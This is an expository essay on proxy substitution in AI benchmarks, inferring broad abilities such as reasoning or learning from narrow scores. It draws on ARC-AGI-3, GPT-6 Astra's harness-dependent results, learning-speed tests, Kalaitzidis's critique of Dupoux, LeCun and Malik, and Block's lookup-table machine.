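# Proxy substitution in AI benchmarks: inferring a broad capability from success on a narrow task

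## Benchmarks, capabilities and the step from one to the other

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most people are interested in a broader ability, such as reasoning or learning, rather than the tasks themselves, and they take a high score as evidence of that ability. Sometimes the score doesn't support this inference. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) calls one form of this mistake proxy substitution, which means treating a measure of success on a narrow task as if it measured the broader ability.

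A recent case shows how people move from a benchmark score to a broader claim. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. The benchmark consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal from the effects of its own moves. The release announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the score under the heading "Abstract reasoning". It also quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation, who saw a step change in how well the model solves unfamiliar environments and in "how efficiently it learns to do so". Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the press briefing and welcomed reporters to the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). However, he was referring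 to the model as a whole rather than to this one benchmark.

The ARC Prize foundation was more careful in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, calling the result meaningful progress but declining to call the model AGI because the games, unlike the real world, have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. By late November, Astra was no longer a special case, as ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from Google and Anthropic above 97% and a newer OpenAI model at 100%.

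Astra did well on these games. To infer from its score that it reasons abstractly or learns efficiently, one also needs a premise about how the games relate to reasoning or learning.

### Performance, capability and process

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a benchmark as a standardised suite of curated data, specific tasks and success metrics that its makers fix beforehand. Because the metric is fixed, the result does not depend on a human questioner's judgement of a conversation, as it does in the Turing test.

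Good benchmarks usually also have held-out data, meaning tasks that the makers withhold from developers so that systems cannot train on them. Astra's 99.9% comes from a "semi-private" set of games, separate from the public ones. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels. The median excludes players who never finished the level, so the baseline reflects the typical successful player, a somewhat higher standard than the typical person.

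All of this concerns performance, which is what a system did on given tasks under given conditions. Those conditions can change scores substantially. Astra scored 99.9% with one particular harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. With the foundation's standard harness, the best score was 62.7%.

A capability is what a system could do across a range of conditions, most of which nobody has tried. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) formalize two ways of understanding this. On the reading they prefer, capability is breadth of performance. The model gets a score f(t), between 0 and 1, on each task t in a large, possibly infinite collection, and a probability distribution Q sets how much each kind of task counts. The model's generality is the average of f(t) over tasks drawn from Q. On the other reading,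 which they call realism, a hidden property of the model explains its scores on all the tasks, and a benchmark is an instrument for detecting that property. People who talk about a model's "intelligence" or "reasoning ability" normally assume realism, often without noticing.

Process is how the system got its result. Suppose three programs finish a maze. One explored it and inferred how the doors work, another had seen nearly the same maze in training, and the third tried routes blindly until one worked. If the scoring rule records only whether they finished, all three get the same score. A rule that counts moves will probably give the blind search a worse score, but it may still score the other two equally. For many purposes this does not matter. Someone who wants a tax return filled in correctly can ignore how the software did it. Process matters when it is part of the capability being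 measured. Learning from feedback is the standard example, because a system that had the answer from the start has not learned anything.

### Weights and context

Whether a model learns during a test depends on what in it can change. Current models are neural networks, layers of simple connected units in which every connection has a numerical strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Developers then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. After release the weights normally stay fixed, but the context keeps changing. The context is the instructions, earlier moves,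 results and notes available to the model when it produces its next output.

Tablan and Taylor (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that an agent (a model that acts over many steps) may solve a difficult request today and start from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow, because its weights have not changed. They added an external memory that turned feedback on each episode into written rules the model could look up later. Success rates rose from trial to trial as the memory filled up, but stayed flat for the same models without it. Each of the two models they tested also improved when it read the memory the other had built, which suggests that the learning was stored in the text and not in either model. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) treats this kind of adaptation as a form of optimisation that improves the context while the weights stay frozen.

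Context greatly affects scores on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's standard harness carries forward the notes a model selects. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. At the lowest effort setting above none, switching to this harness raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. OpenAI had already found the effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

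*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, then records in its own files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so the agent can learn about a game during the test only through its context and files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

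*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that update their own weights in use. But the systems whose scores are in dispute usually have fixed weights and a changing context, and people disagree about whether this amounts to learning. Kalaitzidis holds that a system with fixed weights and no recurrence (no internal state that passes from one step to the next) cannot be coupled to its surroundings by real-time feedback. That may be right about the network alone, but it is less obvious for a network inside a harness, where the agent's move changes the game, the changed game enters the context, and the next move depends on it.

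### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the problem of inferring abilities from scores long before AI researchers did. They call an attribute that cannot be observed directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, a construct, and they try to measure it with test items that depend on it. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct its users want to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the idea its classic form in 1955, arguing that a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to observable measures and to the outcomes it should predict. Forty years later, Samuel Messick emphasized that evidence can support a particular interpretation of a test's scores, not the validity of the test itself.

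Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, combines Messick's view with a stricter definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The chapter's example is a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. The rankings are stable across runs and the benchmark passes every internal check, but the top models are exactly the ones that had the site in their training data. Memorization causes the differences in scores, so the scores don't show that these models can code. Adding more items from the same site would only make the benchmark a more precise measure of memorization.

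Scores alone generally cannot show why models that do well on one task also do well on another. For example, a benchmark might have two items that test one ability and two that test another, and models that do well on the first pair might tend to do well on the second. The two abilities may be separate but correlated, or one general ability may affect all four items, with a smaller special skill for each pair. With suitable parameter values, both explanations predict exactly the same correlations, so collecting more scores cannot distinguish them. That requires other evidence, such as which scores change when a model's training is changed.

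### Two steps in "it passed, so it has the ability"

Inferring an ability from a benchmark score often involves two separate steps. One is generalizing from a narrow task to a wide range of tasks, and the other is inferring from an outcome how the system produced it.

Nguyen illustrates the step from a narrow task to a broader capability with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to test image recognition. Hardly anyone needed software for exactly those categories, so a good score was useful mainly as evidence that the model would handle other images and visual tasks. Nguyen argues that this inference holds only if the model has not trained on the benchmark's data and has learned the concepts that the benchmark was built around.

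The step can fail even between similar tests. OpenAI's announcement lists both ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the same series, under abstract reasoning. On the foundation's list, a model called Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the harness, given how harnesses affected OpenAI's models' scores, but anyone who had inferred from the 81.7% that the model was good at abstract reasoning would not have expected the 2.55%. Dhar and colleagues compared scores on the first two ARC benchmarks with rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that models with higher ARC scores did not reliably rank higher. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison, since human preference is itself a disputable measure of ability.

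The comparison carries limited weight, since human preference is itself a disputable yardstick for ability.

Success on a wide range of tasks does not establish that a system uses a particular process, such as correcting itself by feedback. A thermostat uses feedback to correct itself but can do only one thing, while a model with vast training might do well on thousands of kinds of task without learning anything new during any of them. Adding more varied tasks to a benchmark therefore gives good evidence about breadth but, on its own, weak evidence about process. Testing for a process requires examining the system's internals or its working, or intervening, for example by cutting off the feedback and seeing whether the system still improves.

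Kamradt's remark about Astra involves both steps, because it makes a claim about breadth, that the model handles "novel environments", and a claim about process, that it learns efficiently. The foundation's own caution about closed-ended games applies to the first claim. The action counts help in assessing the second, because they show how much experience of a game the model needed. The model's notes also help. The foundation's staff found that they contained object positions, game rules and unfinished plans, written in the model's own compact shorthand. The notes are evidence that Astra built up a description of each game as it played, which the 99.9% figure could not have shown by itself.

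### The argument of *The Evaluation Trap*

Kalaitzidis, who works at Brown University, published the paper in May 2026. Its main case is a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously, without engineers to manage their training. One of the tests in the proposal counts how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with a human. Kalaitzidis thinks the proposal diagnoses current AI correctly and then picks tests that could not tell whether anyone had cured it. The argument has four links:

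1. The benchmark uses a convergence measure. It records whether, or how soon, performance reaches a set level, whatever process got it there.
2. People assume transfer. They take success on the benchmark as a licence to attribute the broader capability.
3. Developers optimise. They train, tune and select systems for higher scores, so their effort goes into what the benchmark can detect.
4. The resulting systems have the capability only approximately. Under test conditions their outputs resemble those of a capable system, but the mechanism that the capability requires is missing.

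Kalaitzidis adds that the process reinforces itself. As more systems score highly, people come to understand the capability in terms of the benchmark. This goes beyond Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers then reach a limit that their own tests cannot reveal, and respond with more data and longer training.

Each step in the argument needs a different kind of support. Anyone can check whether a benchmark has a convergence measure by reading its scoring rule. Whether people assume transfer, and whether they are wrong to, depends on the benchmark. The argument relies most on the step from optimisation to approximation, which is a causal claim and could be false in particular cases. For example, if the easiest way to get a high score is to acquire the ability itself, then optimising for the score will produce the ability.

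Kalaitzidis reports no experiments, but proposes deriving tests from the mechanism that a capability requires. Kalaitzidis accepts that the framework should be abandoned if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as these tests do.

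## Measuring how fast a system learns

The proposal that Kalaitzidis criticises would judge machines by how quickly they learn. Tests of learning speed are the clearest kind of convergence measure. The tester chooses a task, sets a criterion such as nine correct answers out of ten, and counts how many trials, hours or moves the learner needs to meet it. Psychologists call this count "trials to criterion" and have long used it on animals and children. Its advantage is that the tester can compare a toddler and a neural network that both take 40 trials without a theory of how either one learns.

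### Learning without engineers

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) begin *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* by contrasting children with current AI models. A toddler with a new toy might try it out at random, copy another child or do what a parent says, and switches between these without being told when. An AI model in use, they write, learns essentially nothing. If the world differs from its training data, people have to collect new data, work out a new training recipe and build a new version. Larger training sets don't solve this, because real life keeps changing and producing cases that no data set contains. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that AI developers have outsourced learning to human experts. They use "autonomous learning" to mean that a system learns from its own interactions with the world, picks its own data, switches between ways of learning and monitors its own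 performance.

Their design for such a system has three parts. System A learns by observation, as infants do between six and nine months, when they specialise in human faces and get worse at telling monkeys apart. It cannot select the data it needs next, and it has trouble separating causes from correlations. System B learns by acting and observing the results, like a child learning to walk or a reinforcement learning program. Its main weakness is that it often needs an enormous number of attempts. System M, for meta-control, uses signals such as prediction error and uncertainty to control which of the other two runs and what data each receives. Engineers currently make these choices themselves, for example by training a language model first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning.

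Nobody has built the whole system. Dupoux and colleagues call it a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away, so they also need a way to measure progress. They propose unit tests for the separate parts, such as whether System M switches efficiently between learning modes when the environment keeps changing. For the whole system, they propose two integration tests that compare how fast people and machines learn something new. One counts the trials needed to learn a new video game, and the other counts the hours of exposure needed to acquire a language as well as a child does.

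They argue that benchmarks for particular tasks become less informative as systems become more general, so a test should use tasks that are new to the system. It should also examine learning from start to finish in a realistic setting, because parts that work separately may not work together, and it should reward learning from few examples. They point out that children do this well, learning a whole language at "test time", while current methods do it badly.

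Dupoux and colleagues do not say which video games to use or what score counts as a pass, and they do not limit what a system may know beforehand. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on both measures without the mechanism that autonomous learning requires.

### Two learners with the same score

An example shows what a count of trials leaves out. Anna and Ben each learn to sort a deck of 40 cards into two piles. Every card shows a few coloured shapes and belongs in the left pile if the number of shapes is even. Nobody tells them the rule, but after each card they find out whether they were right. From time to time the tester quizzes them on ten cards from the deck, and the criterion is nine correct.

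Anna and Ben both score 40 trials, but only Anna has learned the rule. She tries colour, then size, then position, and by the fortieth trial she has worked out that the rule is even numbers. She gets nine right on the quiz because she miscounts once. Ben memorises the cards. By the fortieth trial he has seen the whole deck, and he also gets nine right because he has forgotten one card.

Then the tester brings a new deck that has drawings of animals instead of shapes but follows the same rule. Anna needs 3 more trials to confirm that even numbers still go on the left. Ben needs another 40 because he has never seen these cards. The tester could not have predicted this difference from their equal scores on the first deck. Ben's method would have been fine if he only ever had to sort that deck.

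The tester also lost useful information by recording only the number of trials. Ben's quiz scores rise steadily. Once he has memorized half the deck, he can expect to score 7.5 out of 10 by guessing the rest. Anna's scores stay around 5 until she finds the rule, and then they jump. The whole learning curve would have given some evidence of this difference before the test with the new deck.

### Two hours of Atari

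Researchers were already measuring learning speed on video games when Dupoux and colleagues made their proposal. The Atari 100k benchmark scores an agent after about two hours of play on each of 26 old console games. The usual scale puts random play at 0 and a human tester at 1. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), an agent called EfficientZero reached a median of 1.16 and a mean of 1.90. It was the first agent to beat the human on both averages with so little play. An earlier agent, DQN, had a median of 0.96 and a mean of 2.20, but it needed 500 times as much data, or more than five weeks of continuous play.

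EfficientZero's results varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. It outperformed the human on 14 of the 26 games, but two hours were not enough for it to do so on the other 12. Some very high scores pulled the mean well above the median.

Atari 100k fixes the amount of practice and measures the score, whereas trials to criterion fixes the score and counts the practice. One convergence measure from the Atari results is the number of games on which the agent passed the human level within two hours, which is 14. This is already a fairly good result on something like the video-game test. But Dupoux and colleagues would not call such an agent autonomous. They count MuZero, a closely related agent that learns to predict how a game will unfold and plans with those predictions, as a success in a constrained domain where engineers still fix the learning recipe.

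The Atari scores also don't show whether an agent has learned that a ball bounces off a paddle or has learned reactions to particular patterns of pixels. To find out, a researcher would have to change the game after training, for example by recolouring the objects or slowing down an opponent, and measure how much the agent had to relearn.

The BabyLM Challenge also fixes the amount of practice for language models. Since 2023, entrants have trained them on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens, or 10 million in a stricter track. The organisers compare how well the models handle grammar and other aspects of language. This is easier than the test Dupoux and colleagues have in mind, which counts hours of exposure, because written text is already divided into words that a baby would have to find in a stream of sound.

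Learners in all these comparisons also start with different amounts of knowledge. EfficientZero starts each game with an untrained network. A human player has spent years among objects that fall, block and bounce, and has probably played other games. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text, some of it about games. The count starts only when the test begins, so a low count can come from fast learning or useful prior knowledge.

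### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the video-game test, and its makers tried to choose games in which prior knowledge would be of little help. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, proposed in 2019 to define intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In the first two ARC benchmarks, the test-taker saw a few pairs of grids and had to find the rule that turned one into the other. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, players have to gather the information themselves.

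*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and then sees what changed. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The foundation wants to test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out what the goal might be, and planning how to reach it.

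The games assume only knowledge that people acquire very early, for example that objects persist, that some things are inside others and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, keys, flowers or other recognisable symbols, and they can't even rely on the convention that green means "go". The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

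Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. To make sure luck was not enough, the foundation ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they never complete a level after the introductory one. A system that completes a later level has therefore done better than pressing keys at random, but it may have done so in many ways, including by a well-organised search.

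The foundation published 25 of the 135 games, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The withheld games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, partly because the foundation believes that models had trained on huge numbers of tasks resembling those in the earlier ARC tests.

About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two people had completed on their first attempt. When it calls the benchmark 100% solvable by humans, it means that every game met this standard, not that most people solve most of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The rate on the withheld games is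 probably lower, since they are harder.

### Counting actions

The benchmark measures learning speed by counting actions, which are turns in which the player submits a move that affects the game. Reasoning, using a tool or discarding an idea before submitting it doesn't count. A model could write a simulation of the game, try a thousand moves in it and then make one real move, and the foundation would count one action. So the score measures how much experience of the game a system needs, but not how much computing it does with that experience.

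For each level that a system completes, the foundation divides the human number of actions, h, by the system's number, a, and squares the result:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that also takes 10 scores 100%. According to ARC Prize's scoring documentation, a system that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. If the ratio of human to system actions were not squared, 20 actions would score 50%, which the foundation thought too generous for a system that took twice as many actions as a person.

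Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a system that completes only the first four can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficient it is. The benchmark score is the average over all the games, with a maximum of 100%. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Any completed level therefore earns at least 4%, and the example of 100 actions against 10 would not occur in an official run.

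The baseline has changed since the launch. At first the foundation compared each system with the second-best human on each level and capped the level score at 100%. In at least one level, however, a player could make an unlucky early choice and lose any chance of matching the best runs. The cap caused a different problem, because a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one still ended up below 100%. In April 2026 the foundation moved the baseline to the median player who completed the level and raised the cap to 115%, which added about half a percentage point to scores. (The formula as printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper seems to square the cap as well, but the paper's text and the documentation both give 115%.)

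For some levels, the median is still based on very few people. When the number of players is even, the foundation uses the slower of the two middle results. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, which has the most weight of any level in that game, so its baseline is the slower of their two results.

The action count also mixes learning with carrying out the solution. If a level takes 50 actions even for someone who understands it completely, and a typical person spends another 10 finding out how it works, the baseline is 60. A system that needs 20 actions to find out takes 70 in total and scores 73%. In a level that takes only 5 actions to solve, the same two learners would need 15 and 25, and the system would score 36%. In both cases, the system needs twice as many actions as the person to learn how the level works. The foundation estimates how many actions an informed player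 would need, so it could separate the two amounts, but the official score does not.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores are very low even under the benchmark's strict rules, since a model that completed only the introductory level of every game, at human speed, would have scored roughly 2% to 5%, depending on how many levels the games had.

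Much simpler programs had done better on an early version. In a preview competition in 2025, the winning entry scored 12.58% on three withheld games. It used a small network to learn which actions would change the picture, and tried those first. The runner-up mapped the screens it had seen and the moves between them. The foundation described both as informed search, which explores as much of a game as possible to try to find a winning combination. The games were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those of March 2026, but the competition shows that a system can complete some levels without much understanding of the game.

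In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July, the best official score was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

Zeng and colleagues got a very different result with the same underlying models by changing the harness. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. It scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the gain came from retries, though. When the system scored below 80 on a game, they ran the game again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which a human tester on a first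 attempt could not do. In August, NVIDIA (2026) used its own agent system to raise Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from about 30% to 100%.

The foundation had expected something like this and at first kept such results off its official leaderboard. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that scores from a specially built harness mainly reflect its builders' ingenuity. Official runs therefore used the same short prompt for every model and carried the text of each reply over to the next turn.

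A drawback of this policy was that a model's result also depended on how well it handled an unusual form of memory. In July, OpenAI showed how much GPT-5.6 Sol gained from keeping its earlier reasoning. The Decoder reported that Chollet, in response, still ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies made comparisons less equal, but thought this was acceptable as long as the settings and costs were public.

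The disagreement is partly about which set-up best matches a human player's situation. People in the foundation's tests had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier without one. On this view, letting a model keep its reasoning only gives it something people already have. The foundation defends the stricter set-up by arguing that every company's model faces the same conditions, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

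By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation was reporting both kinds of result. It calls the harness that preserves a model's hidden reasoning the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
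| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, although the lowest setting did better than the one above it. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made hardly any difference. A model set to "none" presumably has little hidden reasoning to preserve, so a fuller record of the game may have been enough to produce its score.

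### What Astra's results show about its learning

The action counts behind these scores are more informative than the scores. In the run where Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels (the Provider Adapter at maximum effort), it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The headline score can't reflect this margin because a system reaches the cap of 115% once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. A model that uses slightly fewer actions than people and one that uses half as many can therefore both score 100%.

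The foundation had expected that even an AI that could finish a game would need much more exploration than a person. This remains true of programs that search by brute force. Frontier models' results are closer to all or nothing, because a model that works out how a game works usually finishes in about as many actions as a person. If so, the squared ratio is less useful than its designers hoped for comparing frontier models, since most of the difference between them comes from which levels each model completes.

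Astra was efficient in actions but cost far more per game than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Astra's notes are the best evidence of how it learned. In the game s5i5, it recorded the lengths of several movable parts, then wrote a plan to extend one, retract another and then shorten the first again. It also listed which spot on the screen controlled which operation, which a program that had only searched for a winning sequence would not have needed. In another game, wa30, its notes recorded the turn, the player's position, the direction the player faced and whether the player was carrying anything.

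The foundation also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets a model write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added a program for combat, a third to predict the movements of patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This looks very much like learning from feedback, but the foundation points out that its human testers had no such tools, so the result reflects the model and its tools together.

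These observations are limited evidence about the 99.9% run. They come from games in the public set, and the Provider Adapter, the set-up in which Astra did best, preserves reasoning in a form that the foundation cannot read. It is reasonable to suppose Astra played in much the same way there, since it was the same model and the games were of the same kind, but the notes don't show this directly.

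The foundation considers the result a major milestone. In its view, Astra met the challenge of ARC-AGI-3, which was to build a causal model of an unfamiliar game efficiently and to reach goals without instructions. But when the foundation launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

In April the foundation had used the gap between human and machine performance on the same games as evidence that AGI did not yet exist. The two positions are consistent if the ability to learn such games is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. Failing the test would then be strong evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, while passing would remove only one reason to doubt that it has it.

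### Later scores and the next test

The foundation published its results for the year on December 4, 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard ranking with 81.2%. Three months after the first Astra result, there was almost no room for improvement with the Provider Adapter but still a good deal with the Standard harness.

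Entrants in the foundation's competition had much less computing power and no internet connection. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Frieder's agent ran a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Frieder attributes the agent's score to many design and training choices, and found no single component that explained it. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

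The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks will require a system to come up with new ideas, whereas ARC-AGI-3 required it to discover rules a designer had already put into a game.

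## Proxy substitution: when a task stands in for a capability

Kalaitzidis defines proxy substitution as a fault in which a benchmark "measures task convergence rather than the targeted capability". On such a benchmark, a system that reaches the set performance level by exploiting statistical regularities in the task receives the same score as a system that has the mechanism the capability requires.

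This wording puts the fault in the benchmark. But a score does no harm until somebody draws a conclusion from it, and the same score can support a modest claim and fail to support an ambitious one. It is clearer to treat proxy substitution as a mistake in the step from a score to a claim. People can make this mistake when three conditions hold together:

1. The claim covers more than the task, or it concerns how the system gets its results.
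2. The score registers only the outcome.
3. More than one process could have produced that outcome, and at least one of them would make the claim false.

Anna and Ben both needed 40 trials to learn to sort a deck of cards, but Ben did it by memorising the cards. If the tester concludes that both have learned the rule, all three conditions hold and the conclusion is wrong about Ben. Removing any one condition prevents the mistake. The tester could claim only that both can now sort this deck, include the number of trials on a second deck in the score, or quiz them only on cards that neither had seen, so that memorising would not work.

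Proxy substitution cannot arise when the task tested is itself the capability claimed. Suppose someone claims that a system can produce correct proofs, and a proof checker (a program that verifies every logical step) accepts the system's proofs. Those proofs are direct evidence for the claim, whether the system had a clever idea or tried a billion combinations. One still has to generalise from the theorems tested to similar ones, but that is an ordinary sampling problem. If the claim is instead that the system "understands mathematics" or "finds proofs the way mathematicians do", the process matters, and the same proofs are only indirect evidence.

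### The objection to tests of learning speed

Kalaitzidis applies the definition to the video-game and language tests that Dupoux and colleagues propose. These tests are meant to support the claim that a system learns autonomously.

According to Kalaitzidis, most AI research assumes that learning is improvement on specified tasks, measured on new data of the same kind as the training data. Dupoux and colleagues find current AI inadequate, so they need a richer idea of learning than this. Kalaitzidis looks for one in four older traditions, each with its own account of what learning involves.

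| Tradition | What learning requires | What else could produce a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics (Norbert Wiener) | Correcting errors in real time, in a loop where actions change the surroundings and the surroundings change the next action | Optimisation on data of the same kind |
| Situated cognition (Jean Lave) | Competence that belongs to a person in a setting, not to an isolated individual | Tuning to one particular task |
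| Sociocultural theory (Lev Vygotsky) | Activity that works through tools, signs and social relations | Picking up statistical regularities in language |
| Ecological psychology (James Gibson) | Perceiving by moving around in a real environment | Passive intake of recorded data |

The last step compares these requirements with the scores. Trials and hours measure only when performance reached the criterion. A child might learn the word "ball" while a parent points at one and rolls it across the floor, and a program might learn it from the words that tend to occur nearby. If both use the word correctly after the same number of hours, they get the same score. Kalaitzidis concludes that the tests rely on the assumption that equal outputs imply equal mechanisms, which the four traditions rejected.

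### What Dupoux and colleagues claimed

This objection depends on the premise that Dupoux and colleagues claimed these mechanisms, and for the most part they did not. They cite Gibson for the idea that animals move to see, and mention Vygotsky once, in a list of old controversies about intelligence. Their argument does not draw on Wiener or Lave. They describe their design as "inspired by natural intelligence, but not strictly bound to replicate it".

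Kalaitzidis replies that anyone who bases a claim on a tradition has to preserve the mechanisms essential to that tradition. I find this too strict, since a researcher can borrow one observation from Gibson without adopting all of ecological psychology. Kalaitzidis also says that these traditions, taken seriously, undermine the idea of a single autonomous learner. If so, someone proposing to build an autonomous learner can hardly have been promising what these traditions require.

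Dupoux and colleagues define System B, the part of the design that learns by acting, as adjusting its actions according to the feedback it observes. This also conflicts with Kalaitzidis's cybernetic objection that System B optimises over stored experience and so lacks a real feedback loop. They call their proposal an extension of adaptive control, in which a controller keeps re-estimating its own parameters while it runs, a process close to the loop Wiener had in mind.

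A narrower version of the objection still holds, because a low trial count is not enough to establish autonomous learning as the proposal defines it. Dupoux and colleagues' definition includes processes such as picking one's own data and switching between ways of learning. Engineers could choose the data for a video-game learner and fix in advance when it switches from watching to acting, and a count of trials would not show this.

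Dupoux and colleagues may not make this mistake. They also propose separate tests for the system's parts, and they never say that learning a game quickly would prove autonomy. The objection works better as a warning to anyone who later treats a good game-learning score as that proof.

### Block's machine

A count of trials records little about behaviour, so it can easily hide the process behind it. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even a complete record of perfect behaviour would not guarantee intelligence. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, that being intelligent just means being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

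Block imagined a very large team that goes through every conversation two people could type in an hour and records all those in which one side's remarks make sense. The list is enormous but finite, and a simple machine stores it. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After each reply from the judge, it repeats the search using everything typed so far. The machine would respond sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers.

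He compares this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but once we know how he produced them, we can't infer anything about his own chess ability from them.

Block accepts that an intelligent system could work differently from us. He writes that if we met Martians who behaved like us but whose minds worked differently, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of process, looking everything up in a list, does not count as intelligent. Similarly, an AI system that solves a benchmark problem in an unfamiliar way may still have solved it intelligently.

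Block's machine only has to be conceivable, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. Building it looks impossible because the list would be so long. Block considers an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the list has (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He adds that a smaller list combined with some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things.

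Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes Block's explanation. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, Block's example would not establish that we have to look inside a system to judge it.

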